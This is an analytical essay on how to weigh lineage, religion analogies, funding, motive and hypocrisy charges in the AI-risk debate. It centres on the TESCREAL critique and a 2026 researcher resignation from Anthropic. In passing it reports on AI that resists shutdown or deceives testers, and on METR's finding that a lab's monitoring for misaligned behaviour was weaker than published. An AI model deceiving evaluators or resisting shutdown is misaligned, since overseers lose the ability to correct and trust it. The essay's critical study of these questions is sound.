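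Gebru and Torres then argue that wealthy and influential believers in these ideologies set off the race to build AGI, and that their ideas still drive it, even though many of the people now working on it don't hold them. They say the race already does harm. A system meant to do everything has no defined purpose, so nobody can design proper tests of what it should and shouldn't be used for. Training it uses enormous resources, and companies that talk about saving humanity escape blame for what their products do today. They want developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

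The point about testing is separate from the others. An engineer who had never heard of Galton could make it, and it would be just as good or bad if transhumanism had different origins.

Critics of the acronym TESCREAL mostly object that it is guilt by association. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh made their case in an essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). Both are left-wing futurists, which counts against treating the bundle as a single political outlook. *Against Contractionism*, in Mindplex Magazine, complains that the acronym lets a critic attribute the worst of any believer to all of them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), itself a critical study of how people talk about AGI, likewise warns that sceptics, including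 Gebru and Torres, risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

Brennan grants that the acronym has a use. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped, while Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely decide the future. People who mostly talk to one another can easily miss an assumption they all share. An outsider can see it more easily, just as a medieval peasant who heard American politics explained would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions people share in a conversation as the personal beliefs of everyone in it. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

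Gebru and Torres have defended the acronym. At the Truthdig event, Torres explained that they coined it to save space, because listing every movement linked to each person named in the paper was unmanageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists. Gebru said she had expected an indirect connection with eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one. She pointed to Ben Goertzel, a founder of modern cosmism who popularised the term AGI and who, in her account, wanted AGI in order to create beings beyond the human.

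This is a good answer for Bostrom and Goertzel, who hold several of these views, but a weaker one for an effective altruist who buys malaria nets.

### When lineage is evidence

Whether the history matters depends on what someone wants to prove with it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, asks how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates the people who pursue it. Those are historical questions, so it is not fallacious to use the ancestry of an idea as evidence for answering them.

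*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes researchers in AI ethics who think the influence of these ideologies undermines both the moral and the intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The moral charge is reasonable to investigate, because the public has an interest in knowing if a small group with unusual ideas about the ideal human being is designing a technology for everybody. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the "humanity" in these visions of utopia leaves out Black and other marginalised people. The history of these ideas is a reason to look for that fault, and examining present plans and products will show whether it is there.

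The intellectual part is much weaker. Galton gave eugenics its name and also introduced the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use correlations every day, and they are right to, because anyone can check the mathematics without trusting Galton. Likewise, an argument that a very capable AI system might resist being switched off is sound or unsound regardless of what its author's teachers thought about heredity.

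Where people got a belief does matter when the argument for it is that many people agree. Schopenhauer compared a popular opinion to a fact that a hundred chroniclers copied from one another. Suppose five people tell you something you thought 50% likely, and each is four times as likely to say it if it is true as if it is false. If they reached their views independently, the odds that it is true rise to 1,024 to 1. If four of them merely repeated the first, the odds are only 4 to 1. Many of the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists who say that AI is dangerous are the same people or learned it from the same people, so their agreement should count for less than it seems to. Agreement from someone who reached the conclusion separately should count for more.

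Lineage arguments are also easy to use against the people who make them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critics' own talk of millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. If a view's origins could refute it, this history would refute Gebru and Torres's criticism too.

### Comparisons with religion

Torres has called TESCREALism a new secular religion, created by atheists who felt that their lives lacked the meaning and hope traditional religion provides. This may be partly true as history, but using it as a reason to disbelieve what they say about AI is Bulverism, because it explains the belief without first showing that it is wrong. The same reasoning could equally be used against people who dismiss the danger, since they may do so because they need to feel safe.

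Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. This defends the believers' character, but neither the reply nor the original point about their psychology shows whether they are right about AI.

A claim's resemblance to religious belief also proves little about whether it is true. Gebru and Torres observe that talk of AGI, like much religion, offers paradise or destruction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a single bomb might destroy a whole port. A critic could easily have compared that warning to the Book of Revelation, even though the physics behind it was correct.

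Torres also worries, more practically, that people who expect paradise may come to think anything is permissible to reach it. We can check this against what they do. Brennan reviews the conduct Torres objects to and finds fundraising, advice to governments and efforts to win over influential people, all ordinary activities for a movement. Evidence of something worse would be a good reason to watch the group closely, but it wouldn't show that AI is safe.

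Other versions of the comparison rest on the record of failed prophecy. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and none of those predictions has come true. That is a good reason not to believe in an approaching apocalypse on somebody's word alone, but a weaker reason to reject an argument that can be examined. A preacher who took his date from scripture and a researcher who reasons from how AI systems are trained may both be mistaken, but we can learn very little about the researcher's reasoning from the preacher's failure. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to write down a correct prediction of human extinction. Survivors would see only failed predictions even if the danger had been great.

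That excuse doesn't cover predictions about dates and milestones, which people can score. In the essay, internetofbugs complains that when such predictions miss, doomers simply move the timeline. The example given is the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, who said that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published and had since become a bit longer. But 2027 has not arrived, and forecasters ought to revise their dates when they learn something new. A date that always moves later is a warning sign, because a forecaster who can see that the next revision will be another delay should already have allowed for it.

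The essay also says that no evidence could affect these predictions, which seems to conflict with the complaint that the forecasters keep changing them. Perhaps they would give up a date but never the conclusion. We can find out by asking what they would expect to see over the next two years if they were wrong. They might say that more capable models would become easier to correct and less likely to deceive their testers. An answer like that would rebut the charge. Anyone who refuses to give one deserves less trust as a forecaster, though their arguments may still be good. It is also fair to ask the critics what would make them start to worry.

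The essay's best argument is about prediction rather than faith. Human societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that tiny differences grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. No machine could therefore foresee how humanity would respond to an attack, so the essay concludes that only a believer could be sure the attack would succeed. One answer is that a chess program beats grandmasters without foreseeing their moves, because it only needs a strong reply to whatever they play. But a chess program has the rules and the full position, and an AI system fighting humanity would have neither. This is a real disagreement about what intelligence can achieve, and calling one side a religion doesn't help settle it.

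People have called both e/acc and those who fear AI cults. Outsiders can check part of this charge, such as whether a group punishes members who disagree or defers to one leader on every question. If it does, agreement among fifty members may be little more evidence than the opinion of one.

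## How to judge charges about money, motive and hypocrisy in the AI-risk debate

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026).

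Allies of President Trump soon described the alarm as a plot. David Sacks, an investor who spent a year as Trump's AI czar and still advises him, co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction to Coxon as an organised "doomer" campaign, and suggested that it was a "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Sacks also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy".

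An election that might give somebody a reason to stage a panic isn't evidence that anybody did. Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) offers some evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022, by one reading of tax filings, he received $20,159 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is online gossip and that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Nine days later the outlet Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, claimed that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI-safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with third parties. SmokingJoe copied the claim to a web forum in *Former Anthropic researcher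 Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026).

If the sources are right, Coxon had professional help with publicity and was not candid about it. That is a smaller charge than Sacks's, since a firm can book interviews for someone who decided to resign on his own. The earlier fellowship and grant matter because they may show that Coxon already held these views before he joined a lab. Many people probably gave his warning extra weight because what he saw at work seemed to have frightened him, and they should give it somewhat less if he held the views already. They still have Hubinger's reply, which doesn't depend on who booked the interviews.

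Tyler Johnston made the opposite accusation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), which argues that people with ties to industry were promoting much of the criticism of Coxon and his supporters. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked just after the resignation. The accounts included those of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several political groups that oppose regulation. Johnston has a side too, because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises.

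Johnston's evidence shows who was posting, but it is weak evidence of coordination. Critics would all have started posting after such a big news story even if no one had organised them. Shared scripts or payments for posts would be much better evidence. Johnston also looked for accounts that were promoting the narrative, so we can't use his sample to estimate what share of all the criticism came from industry. He grants that some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties, and that AI-safety groups are also well funded.

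### Do funders steer the people who warn?

Good Ventures provides most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund also gave money to AI-safety groups in 2022, until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

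A funder can shape a debate without bribing anyone, by hiring people who already agree with it and declining to renew the grants of those who change their minds. After ten years of this, a congressional aide might hear the same warning from a think tank, a university centre and a fellow in the next office without realising that one donor pays for all three.

The usual reply is that people who think AI could kill everyone will naturally give to others who already think so, and the pattern of grants would look the same even if no grantee had ever changed an opinion to please a donor. Open Philanthropy has also paid for disagreement. In 2023 it gave one of the top prizes in an essay contest to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a well-known account of how AI might suddenly become dangerous. But a prize costs a funder much less than five years of salary, so it is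 weak evidence about whether a sceptic could get that kind of support.

So the funding is well documented, but the alleged steering is not. Moskovitz's interests are also mixed, because he was an early investor in Anthropic, which would lose business if governments halted AI development. None of this matters much for a published argument that anyone can check. But when a fellow tells a busy senator what "most experts" think, the senator has to trust the fellow, and so should know who pays them. The FTX case adds very little. Bankman-Fried's grantees failed to see through him, which may count against their judgement of donors but has no bearing on whether AI systems are safe.

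Industry spends heavily as well. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed a midterm operation of more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher rules. Leading the Future, another group that opposes strict regulation, has taken money from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. A reader who distrusts a safety institute because of its donors has at least as much reason to distrust an advertisement from any of these groups.

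### Do the labs exaggerate the danger for profit?

This charge has two versions, which predict different behaviour. In one, the labs want regulation because a large company can afford lawyers and safety audits and a small rival can't. In the other, fear helps sell the product. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's April 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, makes the second charge against Sam Altman of OpenAI. She compares his warnings with the panic over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that was said to have swung elections with Facebook data. That panic made Facebook look good to advertisers, who would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Investors and engineers may likewise be drawn to a company that says it is building the most powerful technology in history.

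Trump's question about why CEOs would seek rules that could cripple their own companies is a good objection to the first version. Its defenders have to answer that the rules would hurt somebody else more, and we can test that against actual bills. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. A company using fear to get regulation passed would have had an obvious reason to support this bill, so OpenAI's record fits the sales theory better.

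Anthropic's record fits the first version more closely. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California law that makes large developers publish their safety policies, and Newsom signed it. Both bills spared small companies, which counts against the charge that Anthropic wanted to shut them out. Critics had a point about open models, because a developer that lets anyone download and modify its model has more to fear from liability than one that keeps its models on its own servers, as Anthropic does. But a lab that was sincerely worried about AI risk would have supported these bills too. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

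Neither version explains why people outside the labs, with no AI products to sell, say the same thing, though they could all be wrong. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should at some stage expect machines "to take control". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, issued similar warnings as a university professor.

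A buyer should therefore discount a lab's claims about how powerful its products are, and a legislator should check whom a lab's preferred rule would hurt. Even someone who disregards the labs' warnings must still consider Turing, Hinton and the published research.

### Are labs that warn while building hypocrites?

The computer scientist Cal Newport presents this charge as a dilemma. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport says that if the labs believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

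The labs' usual defence is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better to have careful people in the lead. This answers the charge of contradiction, because Newport's dilemma leaves that position out. Suppose a lab's managers put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they drop out and 17% if they stay in. They can believe that they are helping to build something with a 17% chance of killing everybody and still think they should continue. The comparison with Ford fails here because none of Ford's customers will burn if it stops making trucks, but a lab's staff may still be killed by a rival's mistake after the lab closes.

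But the defence depends on those two numbers, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust. If the lab's presence makes its rivals hurry, the risk might be 23% with it and 20% without it, and by the same reasoning the managers should quit. The defence is also suspiciously convenient, because every lab can use it at once by pointing to the others, and it never requires anyone to give up a profitable business.

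We can at least ask whether the labs would accept a limit that bound all of them, since they could then no longer use their rivals as an excuse. Johnston reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways of "pacing" frontier development after Coxon resigned, and that more than 1,000 lab employees had done so in July. This is less than Newport demands, but it is what we would expect from people who believed their own defence. It will be much stronger evidence if they support a specific limit when one is proposed. Musk's record gives some reason for doubt, because in March 2023 he both signed an open letter asking every lab to pause for six months and set up his own AI company.

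Even if Musk signed the letter only to slow down his competitors, that would not weaken its case for a pause. The second half of Newport's dilemma has the same limit, because a cynical lab's warning can be true even if the lab doesn't believe it.

A commenter on Newport's article pointed out that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed a grave risk and carried on. Another objected that the oil companies hid the danger while the labs advertise it. That difference matters for judging motives, but the example still shows that a company may keep selling a product that is as dangerous as its own scientists think. Newport also assures readers, as a computer scientist, that people can build very useful AI products without moving towards catastrophe. That is testimony too, and readers can ask him for the argument behind it.

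### Whose salary depends on not understanding?

The novelist Upton Sinclair said that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when "his salary depends upon his not understanding it", a remark about self-deception rather than lying. In the AI-risk debate, people usually quote it against employees of AI companies, whose shares could make them rich if development continues.

Questions about financial motive apply equally to people who warn about AI risk for a living. If everyone became convinced that AI was safe, a safety institute would have to close, and Techdirt accuses some advocates of running "Panic-as-a-Business". But the article also quotes Yann LeCun, who compared fear of AI with an apocalyptic religion, without discussing what his employer stood to gain. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building AI models and had good reason to want light regulation.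 Critics who earn their living from books, newsletters or industry grants also have a financial interest in their position. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, so he would lose from the slowdown that Coxon's supporters want.

Nearly everybody who studies AI full-time is paid for it, so we can't use Sinclair's remark to decide which side is right. But it does help to notice when someone speaks against their own interest. Suppose a safety institute would warn of danger 95% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not. Its warning should multiply the odds of danger by only about 1.2. An ordinary lab employee might give the same warning 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not, in which case the employee's warning should multiply the odds by 6.

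According to the account that circulated in September, Coxon left two months before his shares vested. If that is right, his warning cost him money, which makes it more credible. Hubinger's case is less clear, because he was criticising his employer in public but also leads a team whose work matters more if the danger is real.

### Track record and withheld evidence

A forecaster's past results are often a better guide than their motives. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Company leaders, who have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, were slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress. AI experts underestimated it, and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated it by more. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90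 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July.

Todd has an interest of his own, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people to work on AI risk and has taken money from Open Philanthropy. But anyone can compare the old forecasts with what happened. A more serious problem is that 18 months of fast progress will make anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate. The results also cover only the pace of progress. They are a reason to take company leaders more seriously when they say much stronger systems are coming soon, but nobody has a track record of predicting whether such systems will kill us.

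Motive and reputation matter most where outsiders can't see the evidence. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

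Even a careful reader of the full public report would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. It is reasonable here to ask what Anthropic gains by appearing safe. Readers also have to trust METR, which depends on the labs for access and so has a reason to stay on good terms with them. That worry is smaller because METR was willing to publish such a harsh judgement.

### How these charges affect readers

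In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how such charges affect belief in scientific claims, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults. Participants read unfamiliar claims, such as a Dr. Martinez's claim that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims came with a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both. The table gives the fall in belief as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a measure of how much responses varied. By convention, .2 is a small effect and .5 a medium one.

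| Added information | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | .44 | .39 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | .51 | .50 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | .58 | .65 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | .41 | .58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | .05 | .06 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | .11 | .08 |

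The differences among the first four rows were not statistically significant, and the last two attacks had no significant effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected the flaw in the study to do more damage than a conflict of interest. Participants may have reasoned better than this result suggests. They knew nothing about the foot powder except that Dr. Martinez vouched for it, so either kind of attack removed most of their reason to believe him. The slurs on competence may have failed partly because they rested on reputation, while an official ethics committee had confirmed the fabrication.

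People seem to notice a vested interest much less when it belongs to a critic. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed short news articles to 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 Australians. In each article a scientist made a claim, and a second expert called the findings debatable. Sometimes this critic worked for a company with something to lose, such as a maker of weight-loss pills. The students believed the original claim slightly more when the critic had such an interest (6.06 against 5.67 on a scale from 0 to 10). In the other two samples, the critic's interest made no significant difference to belief.

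The two studies differ in more than whose interest was at stake. Barnes and colleagues told participants that Dr. Martinez had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. Van Antwerpen and colleagues gave only the critic's affiliation and left participants to work out why it mattered, and some of their critics had a rival theory to defend rather than money to lose. They also measured belief in the other scientist's claim. Australian participants were asked about the critic as well, and they trusted a critic with a vested interest less (3.96 against 4.95), but this did not make them believe the original claim more.

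Neither study was about AI, but both are relevant to how people follow the quarrel over Coxon. Readers see the charge stated outright when the words "funded by effective altruists" appear beside a warning, but when only a policy group's name appears beside a rebuttal, they have to know or look up who funds the group.
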